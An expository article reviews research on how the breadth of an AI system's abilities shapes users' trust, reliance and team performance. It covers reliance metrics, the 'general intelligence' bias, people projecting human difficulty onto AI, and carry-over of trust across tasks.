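# How the breadth of an AI system's abilities affects the people who work with it

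## Capability scope, reliance and the measurement of team performance

Capability scope, or breadth, is the range of different tasks that an AI system can attempt. A narrow tool does one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, covers many unrelated tasks through one interface. It will attempt a translation, a tax question, a poem and a bug fix, but it does some of these much better than others. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A system that also takes actions, such as sending mail or editing files, is an agent.

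People who work with an AI system have to decide when to use its output. The system's capability boundary, also called a frontier or an error boundary, separates the tasks on which it is reliable enough to use from those on which it is not. The maker of a narrow tool sets much of this boundary in advance by leaving out other tasks. Users of a general assistant have to find the boundary themselves, and how much they benefit from the extra breadth depends a good deal on how well they find it.

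### Breadth, level, autonomy and label

Capability level is how well a system does a given task, as distinct from how many tasks it attempts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, as having one axis for performance (depth) and another for generality (breadth), with autonomy graded separately. The framework's definition of generality, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), counts only the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That definition is too narrow for studying people who work with AI. Scope has to include the tasks that a system attempts and does badly, because those are the ones that hurt its users.

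In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale of breadth that runs from 1 (a single speciality, such as one game) through 2 (a family of related tasks) and 3 (several domains that require different cognitive abilities) to 5 (every human cognitive task). They rate autonomy and efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings) on two separate scales.

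| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, and newer models have long since replaced both language models. Still, the table gives strong reason to treat breadth and autonomy as separate properties. A program that can only play Go ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, and the two language models have the same breadth but differ on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a model's profile can change when a developer gives it tools or memory, or puts it into a different product.

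Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. An agent that can do less may have more autonomy than one that can do more. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user before using them.

Users directly see only a system's displayed scope, which is the range of tasks it can do according to its interface or label. In the model of trust in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which draws on research on pilots, plant operators and human relationships, people form beliefs about a machine from the information that reaches them, much of it through a display. Information about the designer's purpose supports trust, since operators who know what a machine is for tend to trust it for that use. The label "contract summariser" conveys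 a purpose much more clearly than an empty box that invites any question. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models can foster an "illusion of universal competence" which hides their weak spots, but they do not measure the size of this risk. Displayed scope can also be smaller than actual scope, as when a company puts a general model behind a button that does one thing.

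Studies often change several of these properties at once. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with LLM agents on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution did not align users' trust with the quality of the results, and the researchers suspect that plausible-looking plans misled people. This result cannot be attributed to breadth, because the system could also act and the experiment varied user involvement rather than breadth or the ability to act. Comparisons between a chatbot and a specialist product have a similar problem, since the underlying model, the interface and the label usually differ along with the number of tasks. A cleaner test would hold the model and the tasks fixed and change only what users may do with the system, or what they are told about it.

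### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, whether they accept, check, change or ignore it. Beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance, but other factors also affect this process. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or the effort of engaging it may exceed the benefit. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

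The gap between attitude and behaviour shows up among software engineers. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use Among Software Engineers* (2026), most participants said they would not put LLM-written code into a production system without human review. Frequent reliance on LLMs as a source of support was nevertheless common, particularly among those in early and mid-career. (Reviewing the code and asking the model for help all day are perfectly compatible. They are just not the same thing.)

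Over-reliance means using the system where it does worse than the person, and under-reliance means not using it where it does better. The older automation literature calls these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give cases of each. When the automated navigation system of the ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

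These definitions compare the system with the person. Most experiments use a simpler measure that scores each answer separately, so accepting a wrong answer counts as over-reliance and rejecting a right one counts as under-reliance. This can mislead, because someone who is right 70% of the time and hands the task to a tool that is right 90% of the time has chosen well but will still accept a wrong answer one time in ten. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a resulting contradiction. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that the person used the AI too little. Yet most of the loss often comes from wrong AI answers that people accepted, which the usual scoring labels as over-reliance.

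Their remedy is to define reliance as a probability. Write y_H for the person's own answer, y_AI for the system's answer and a for the final decision. The reliance level is then

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the chance that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Over-reliance is a γ above that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information, and under-reliance is a γ below it. Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in performance in two. Let R be the payoff of the ideal decision-maker, R_m the best payoff possible at the person's actual reliance level, and B the payoff the person actually gets. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the better of person and AI alone. The reliance loss, (R − R_m)/Δ, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss, (R_m − B)/Δ, comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

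Researchers have not settled on this or any other measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of scoring the same behaviour. When a person starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and adopts it, ten studies take the traditional view and call this appropriate reliance, ten take the "appropriateness" view and call it correct AI reliance, and two take the "dominance" view and call it beneficial over-reliance. When the person starts wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, this counts as over-reliance in the traditional view but is not scored in the appropriateness view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such cases are left out because, when the person and the AI already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

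The appropriateness view therefore uses two fractions. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Studies that report a rate of "over-reliance" may thus be measuring quite different things. Trust questionnaires do not solve this problem, since in Raees and Papangelis's interpretation a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

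These measures fit narrow tools better than general assistants. To compute the two fractions, an experimenter must record the person's own answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. But people often consult a chatbot before they have an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that LLM output may also be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Such output can't be counted as simply right or wrong. Even when it can be, the counts don't distinguish people who weighed the advice from those who merely complied, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, who may treat advice differently from professionals doing their own jobs.

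### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three properties of well-placed trust. One is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short is distrust and tends to lead to disuse.

Resolution is how precisely people's trust in a system reflects differences in its capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. For example, someone may know that a system is worse at one task than at another without knowing how much worse.

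Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust reflects what each function or mode can do, and low when they hold one opinion of the whole machine. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in the machine's capability from moment to moment instead of its long-run record. Functional specificity hardly applies to a narrow tool with a single function. With a general assistant it may matter more than anything else, because a user can judge the system as a whole correctly and still misjudge how well it will do the task in front of them.

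A general opinion of a system is still useful. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) distinguishes "local" trust, in a robot's performance in a given context, from "global" trust in the robot overall, and argues for supporting both. People in a new situation have no local experience to rely on, so they often start from beliefs formed on other tasks. The influence of these beliefs is called carry-over.

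### Augmentation, synergy and an illustration

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two common standards for judging a team of person and machine. The team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than the better of the two alone. The paper, a meta-analysis, found augmentation on average but not synergy. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy.

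An example with invented numbers shows how breadth matters here. A person does three equally common tasks and gets 70% right on each. A narrow tool does only the first task, with 90% accuracy. A general assistant does all three, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 30%. When the person uses either system on a task, they always accept its answer.

| Arrangement | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
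| Person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Narrow tool | 90% | 70% | 70% | 76.7% |
| General assistant, user knows where it fails | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80.0% |
| General assistant, user trusts it everywhere | 90% | 80% | 30% | 66.7% |
| General assistant, user judges it by its average and drops it | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |

The assistant does everything the narrow tool does at least as well, and it can also improve performance on the second task. Yet two of its three users perform worse than the person with the narrow tool, and the one who trusts it on everything would do better with no AI.

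The user who drops the assistant correctly believes that its average accuracy is 66.7%, and does all the work themselves because their own accuracy is 70%. Their trust in the system as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but it has no functional specificity, so they score ten points lower than they could. Poor resolution can also do harm on its own. Suppose a user ranks the three tasks correctly but expects accuracies of 78%, 76% and 72%, a range of six points when the true range is 60. Because every estimate is above their own 70%, they hand over all three tasks.

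Guo and colleagues' two losses, reliance loss and discrimination loss, can be calculated from the same numbers by counting whole tasks instead of single disagreements. The best available score is 80%, and the better of the person and the assistant alone scores 70%, so working together can add at most ten points. A user who trusts the assistant on every task scores 13.3 points below the best, all of it reliance loss. A user who hands over two tasks, which is the right number, but picks the first and the third scores 63.3%, and the whole 16.7-point shortfall is discrimination loss.

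How dependable must the user be for the general assistant to beat the narrow tool? Suppose they always use it on the first two tasks and keep back the third, doing it themselves, a fraction k of the time. The second task gains them 10 points over the narrow tool. On the third they lose 40 points whenever they fail to keep it back, or 40(1 − k) on average. The assistant comes out ahead if

10 > 40(1 − k), that is, if k > 0.75.

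So the user must withhold the third task from the assistant more than 75% of the time. This threshold depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss. If the assistant scored 60% on the third task instead of 30%, the potential loss would be only 10 points, and withholding the task even occasionally would be enough.

The best user achieves synergy over the whole workload, scoring 80% with the assistant, against 70% for the person alone and 66.7% for the assistant alone. However, the pair does not beat the better of the two on any single task. The whole gain comes from giving each task to whichever does it better, so an experiment that tested one task at a time would miss it. The narrow tool poses a different problem, because it has no score of its own on the two tasks it cannot attempt. Vaccaro and colleagues required a figure for the AI alone, so they left out tasks that an AI cannot do by itself.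 That rule is reasonable for a meta-analysis, but it means that narrow tools are judged only on tasks within their scope.

The illustration leaves out the effort of learning where the assistant fails and of checking its answers. The informed user's lead over the narrow tool is 3.3 points, or one extra correct answer in every thirty tasks, and a small amount of checking would be enough to offset it. A study by He and colleagues found that involving users in an agent's planning and execution put a high cognitive load on them and lowered their confidence in their decisions.

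Errors on different tasks seldom do equal harm, either. If a mistake on the third task does twice as much harm as a mistake on the others, the break-even point rises from 75% to 87.5%. If it does a quarter as much, even a user who trusts the assistant on every task does as well as a user of the narrow tool. This is one reason Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs rather than error counts.

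The effort of switching between tools favours breadth. Someone who added a second narrow tool that did the second task at 80% would reach 80%, matching the best user of the general assistant without needing to know where the tools fail. But they would have two products to pay for and learn, and would have to pick the right one each time. That is a small nuisance with three tasks. For someone whose work contains fifty, using a separate tool for each may be a greater burden than the occasional bad answer from a general assistant.

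## How people judge untried tasks from the answers they have seen

A general assistant will attempt far more tasks than anyone can test it on. Users try it on a few and guess from the answers how it would do on the rest. In the three-task example, a good guess made the general assistant the best choice, and a bad one could make it worse than having no AI. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have measured such guesses directly. Much of what they found suggests that people judge AI systems by rules of thumb that work well for judging other people. For instance, a person who can do calculus can nearly always do long division, but a language model that can do calculus may still make mistakes in long division.

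### Performance on the tasks people choose

The usual way to score a model is to fix a set of questions in advance and count the correct answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write this score as

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

Here x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer to it, t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and p(x) is the share of the workload that the question makes up. This suits a narrow tool, whose workload is more or less known before anyone uses it. With a general assistant, people decide what to hand over, so Vafa and his co-authors replace the fixed share with h(x|f), the share of question x among those that people choose to give to model f:

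Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

A better model can raise its score in use by answering more questions correctly, but it can also lower that score if it leads people to give it questions it can't answer.

Suppose one model correctly answers every question that a second model does, and some others besides. The first model scores at least as high on any fixed set of questions, but it can score lower when people choose which questions to give each model. For example, someone could give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. They would then score 0 with the better model and 1 with the worse. No real user behaves like this, and the example proves only that a reversal is possible.

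Vafa and colleagues also give a more realistic example. A narrow model can do only arithmetic. A broad model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. Users of the narrow model see that it is good at arithmetic and use it only for that. Users of the broad model conclude that it is good at maths and give it all three kinds of question. With ten questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

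| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 10 right | not used | not used | 10 right, 0 wrong |
| Broad model | 10 right | 10 wrong | 10 right | 20 right, 10 wrong |

Vafa and colleagues call the broad model worse in the sense that its accuracy is 67%, compared with 100% for the narrow model. But the broad model also gives twice as many correct answers. If a correct answer has value g, an error does harm c and an unanswered question counts as zero, the narrow model is worth 10g and the broad one 20g − 10c. The broad model is therefore worse only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good (c > g). That is plausible for questions about drug doses, but much less so for pub quiz questions.

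The comparison changes if the users of the narrow model do the calculus themselves. If they get a fraction r of it right, their total is 10g + 20rg − 20(1 − r)c, which is higher than the broad model's total whenever r is above one half. This is true however large the penalty c for an error is, because all thirty questions now get answered in both cases, so the case with more correct answers has the higher total.

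People's use of AI only loosely follows their expectations of how well it will do, although the discussion so far has assumed that they hand over the tasks they expect it to do well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how often people predicted they would use AI for a task with how often people actually used it. The two rates differed significantly on 8 of 12 easy tasks and 3 of 12 difficult ones, and on most of the easy tasks actual use was higher. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Surveys of what people believe about a system may therefore miss much of what they use it for, particularly when the task is trivial and the chatbot is already open.

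### How far one answer carries

After seeing a model's answer to one question, people form a belief about whether the same model would answer another question correctly. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that takes the first question and its answer and gives this belief.

In an online survey, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name the model. It collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects such as mathematics and law, and BIG-Bench Hard contains puzzles chosen because they were difficult for language models.

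In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers changed nobody's mind. The researchers then used a program to pick pairs that seemed likely to change beliefs, and concentrated the survey on those. The full dataset therefore contains many more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

People changed their minds in fairly regular ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of the two questions whether a belief would change. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT reached 0.81 on new pairs. A rule that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. So the content of the questions affects whether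 people change their beliefs, beyond the effects of the task and whether the first answer was correct.

BERT's predictions also give some idea of what the rules are. For random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. BERT predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colours would do little to change beliefs about advanced chemistry, but that a wrong one would be more likely to change them. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

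These inferences are sensible about a person, but they were wrong about Llama-2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one puzzle about a football team but not in another with almost the same wording. In each case, respondents who had seen the correct answer became more confident about the question the model got wrong.

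### Larger models and costly errors

Do such mistakes make better models worse in practice? Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, by checking people's estimated beliefs against the models' actual answers. For a single question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on errors. People score well if they are confident where the model is right and doubtful where it is wrong. The weight α works like the ratio of c to g in the calculus example. Using the model is worthwhile when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a weight of 1 means using it whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, and a weight of 99 means using it only when one is 99% sure. The researchers scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The table has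 five of the eight models.

| Threshold for use | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% sure | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% sure | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% sure | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst only at 99%, where Alpaca leads. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to overuse the models when errors are serious.

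The evidence for this is weaker than the reversal in the table suggests. GPT-4 trails Alpaca by 0.013 at the 99% threshold, a gap calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, because the survey respondents did not judge these eight models by name. On a second measure of fit, GPT-4 is still the best of the eight at the 95% threshold and drops to last only at 99%.

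The scaling, which divides each model's score by the total weight of that model's own answers, matters more. At the 99% threshold, a model that gets 70% of questions right has about 98% of its weight on the questions it gets wrong. The score then measures little more than how much people doubt the model on those questions, and having fewer of them barely improves it. People's confidence in the model on questions it gets wrong works out to a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4, and is slightly higher for GPT-4. This supports the claim that people are no better at spotting where the stronger model will fail, but it doesn't show that the stronger model does more damage overall, because that model also fails less often.

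### The "general intelligence" bias

Most random pairs of questions in the survey changed no beliefs, but an earlier experiment suggests that people do apply what they learn about an AI system's ability on one topic to other topics, at least when the topics are similar. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers took the AI scores from variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, two early question-answering systems that use language models, and picked variants about as accurate on each topic as the human comparison.

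Participants expected much more of the AI than of another person. Those who never saw any true scores thought the AI would get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and that another person would get only 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after all sixteen sets, people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to study how people thought abilities in the four topics were related. The method explains a score by the difference between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. One version of their model gave each agent a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each topic. The second fitted people's estimates better for both humans and AI, so participants did recognize that an agent could be better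 at some topics than others. But they treated the AI's four abilities as much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the true correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

Feedback could make people's estimates less accurate. After the first round of feedback on the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. By the last round, their estimates still differed too little between topics. This differentiation, which Lee and See's account of trust calls functional specificity, had improved but remained poor.

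The bias and the sparse survey results are compatible. Kelly's four topics were all multiple-choice trivia, and participants saw scores on whole sets of questions. Vafa's random pairs could combine a question about a sitcom with an arithmetic problem, and respondents saw a single answer. People may well believe in a general talent for quizzes without believing that it extends to everything. However, only about 68 people in the trivia study judged an AI system with feedback, and all were online workers doing one kind of task.

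### Projection of human difficulty

If people think of an AI system as having something like a general ability, they need a way to estimate it from a few answers. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that they do it as they would for a person. Success at something hard is good evidence of high ability, and failure at something easy is good evidence of low ability. The trouble lies in deciding what counts as hard. In their model, the difficulty that people perceive for the AI is a mixture:

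perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI).

The weight λ is the degree to which people project human difficulty onto the AI. When λ is 0, they see how hard each task is for the AI itself, and when it is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for the AI.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easiest ones and much better on the hardest.

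In the first experiment, 911 people tried ten of the problems themselves and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Estimates fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT with every ten-point rise in the share of humans who failed a problem. Estimates for ChatGPT ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate did not vary with difficulty. People therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

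Participants next saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. Both predicted effects appeared. According to the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The second, weaker effect is behind the familiar complaint that a chatbot that can't count the letters in a word can't be any use for serious work.

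The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people, which looks like partial projection. But Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that much of the gap arose instead because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths in general. When they compared the ratings of ChatGPT with the ratings of people given by the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slopes were almost the same. Kelly and colleagues' data fit the idea of projection less well. Participants' estimates of another person's performance were tied to their own performance, but a model that treated their view of the AI as separate from their view of themselves fitted slightly better. Trivia may be a special case, because people tend to think computers are good at looking up facts.

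Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison of people's predictions about humans and models, using high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents saw one answer and predicted whether the same human or model would get another question right. Their confidence predicted the human's performance better than the model's, as one would expect if people apply to models a rule they learned from people.

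Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Most users know little about how a model works or what data it learned from, so how hard a task is for humans is a reasonable place to start. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the bias, but might take a very long time to find out that the system was useful. The harm from projection depends on how much the AI's pattern of success differs from a human one.

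### All-or-nothing adoption

A person who fully projects, and who sums up the AI in a single ability, has trouble dividing work between people and machines. If the AI beats people on hard problems, the person infers that it has more ability than people do and expects it to do better on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using the AI for only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it would be best. People end up using it for everything or for nothing, like the two unsuccessful users of the general assistant in the earlier illustration.

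An experiment tested a milder version of this prediction with problems of two colours. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems, which were at grade-school level, and 23% of the green ones, which were at high-school level. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a human or the AI, and after each one saw whether their choice had solved it. Then they decided who should do ten more of each colour. One group of 59 people worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other group, of 58, worked with a "black box", which the researchers described without human terms.

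In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the remaining problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best split gave blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, and 55% of the Morgan group chose it, compared with 73% of the black-box group. The first difference is better supported, because it also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people and the second did not. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that earlier sample misjudged which colour was harder, so they told the second sample the school level of each colour's problems.

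Even with Morgan, most people found the split that full projection rules out, so the extreme version of the theory describes at most a minority of people. Over-adoption also did fairly little harm here. On the final twenty problems, the best split would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. Rejecting the AI entirely would therefore lose more than three times as many correct answers as relying on it for every problem.

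### Errors that no person would make

People may project other things besides difficulty. Some wrong answers are mistakes that a person might make, and others are bizarre. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this difference matters to users of Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey is a narrow tool. It matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but only the first is the kind of misunderstanding one would expect from a person.

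The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but other parents judged one answer much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good exchanges followed by two failures, which were reasonable for half the participants and unreasonable for the rest. Belief in the accuracy of the chatbot, Dewey, fell 80% further after unreasonable failures, and trust fell 75% further. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a library of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second.

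The effect on beliefs and on the choice of link is convincing. The result on later use rests on roughly 6 people in one group and 15 in the other, so it deserves less weight. It is harder to say whether the parents overreacted. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out, and anyone put off by the baby food missed out on that help. But a matching system that confuses car seats with baby food might really be worse than one that stays on the subject, and an experiment with a single chatbot can't show whether it is.

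A more recent experiment gives projection less support. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams. They had to write the instructions themselves and would earn 50 cents for each success.

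More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams had little effect on reliance. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161) and did not grow with more errors. There was some effect on attitudes, since errors on easy diagrams lowered ratings of how useful AI is in general significantly more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036).

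Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing alignment, which is whether the tool fails where the user expects it to, from clarity, which is how sure the user is about where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do, so they rely on it without hesitation. In the experiment, the pattern "fails on the simple ones" was about as easy to notice as "fails on the complex ones". If reliance depends on clarity, we would expect similar bids.

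There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small difference. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so people who saw the tool fail on more of the easy ones also saw it succeed on more of the hard ones. Under projection, the easy failures lower the tool's apparent ability and the hard successes raise it. In the simplest model from item response theory, the Rasch model, the odds of success are e^(θ − δ), where θ is ability and δ is difficulty. In this model, a tool is less likely to solve a hard task and fail an easy one than to do the reverse, by a factor of e^(δ_easy − δ_hard), which does not depend on θ. The two patterns are therefore equal evidence about ability, and only the number of successes matters. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this problem in their belief experiment by revealing a single answer.

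The diagram study is therefore good evidence against a general dislike of tools that fail at easy things, but much weaker evidence against projection, which in this simple form predicts no difference in the bids.

### What better models may have changed

The diagram experiment used planted errors, so its result does not depend on any particular model. The other studies used systems that are several generations old. Kelly and colleagues ran theirs in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and the strongest model Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4. Current models answer far more of the questions in these studies correctly.

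Better answers change the consequences of projection more than they change the evidence that people project. If a newer model solved all 414 of Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems, people with the same beliefs would underestimate it at every level of difficulty, by about 10 points on the easiest problems and 35 on the hardest. They would rely on it too little for these problems, and the danger of relying on it too much would lie mainly in other kinds of task that people find easy but the model still fails. Dreyfuss and Raux cite tests of general assistants and computer-using agents from 2023 and 2024 in which such tasks were common, but those tests are becoming dated.

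Users have probably changed too. Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to shift with experience and recommended repeating the survey over time. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Anthis and colleagues found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. Projection may fade as people hear more about the odd ways these systems fail.

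Higher accuracy also makes the remaining weak spots harder to find by trial. Someone who tries ten questions has only a 3% chance of seeing no errors if the model is right 70% of the time, but a 60% chance if it is right 95% of the time.

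## How trust in one function spreads to the others

The experiments on inference described so far mostly showed people one answer, or a score on a quiz, and asked what they concluded from it. Someone who uses a general assistant at work gathers more evidence. They might watch it correct thirty sentences, form an opinion of how good it is, and then ask it to plan a business trip. Applying that opinion to planning helps if the assistant is about as good at planning as it is at grammar, and misleads them if it is much better or worse.

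### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured carry-over between tasks directly. They had 240 American adults work through three tasks with a single AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in one of six orders, assigned at random. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the picture questions.

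Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to answer correctly and how confident they were in their own ability. In each round they either answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer for them, and they could earn a bonus for good performance. Whichever they chose, they then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and gave both ratings again. Everyone therefore received the same evidence about the assistant. Real users often don't, because someone who stops using an assistant for grammar no longer sees how well it handles grammar.

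The grammar task had only two possible answers, so an assistant that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing. It is best seen as a broken function, not a realistic picture of a current language model.

### The size of the carry-over

Biswas and his co-authors related what people expected at the start of a new task to what they believed at the end of the previous one:

starting expectation = constant + β × (final belief about the previous task) + adjustments for the task, its position and the person.

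β would be 0 if people started afresh with each task and 1 if they transferred their whole opinion. The estimate was 0.296, compared with 0.432 in a simpler model that pooled everyone's answers without adjusting for general differences between people.

Suppose two people finish the picture questions, and one now thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time while the other thinks 40%, a gap of 50 points. Their expectations for the next task will differ by about 15 points on the main estimate, or about 22 on the pooled estimate.

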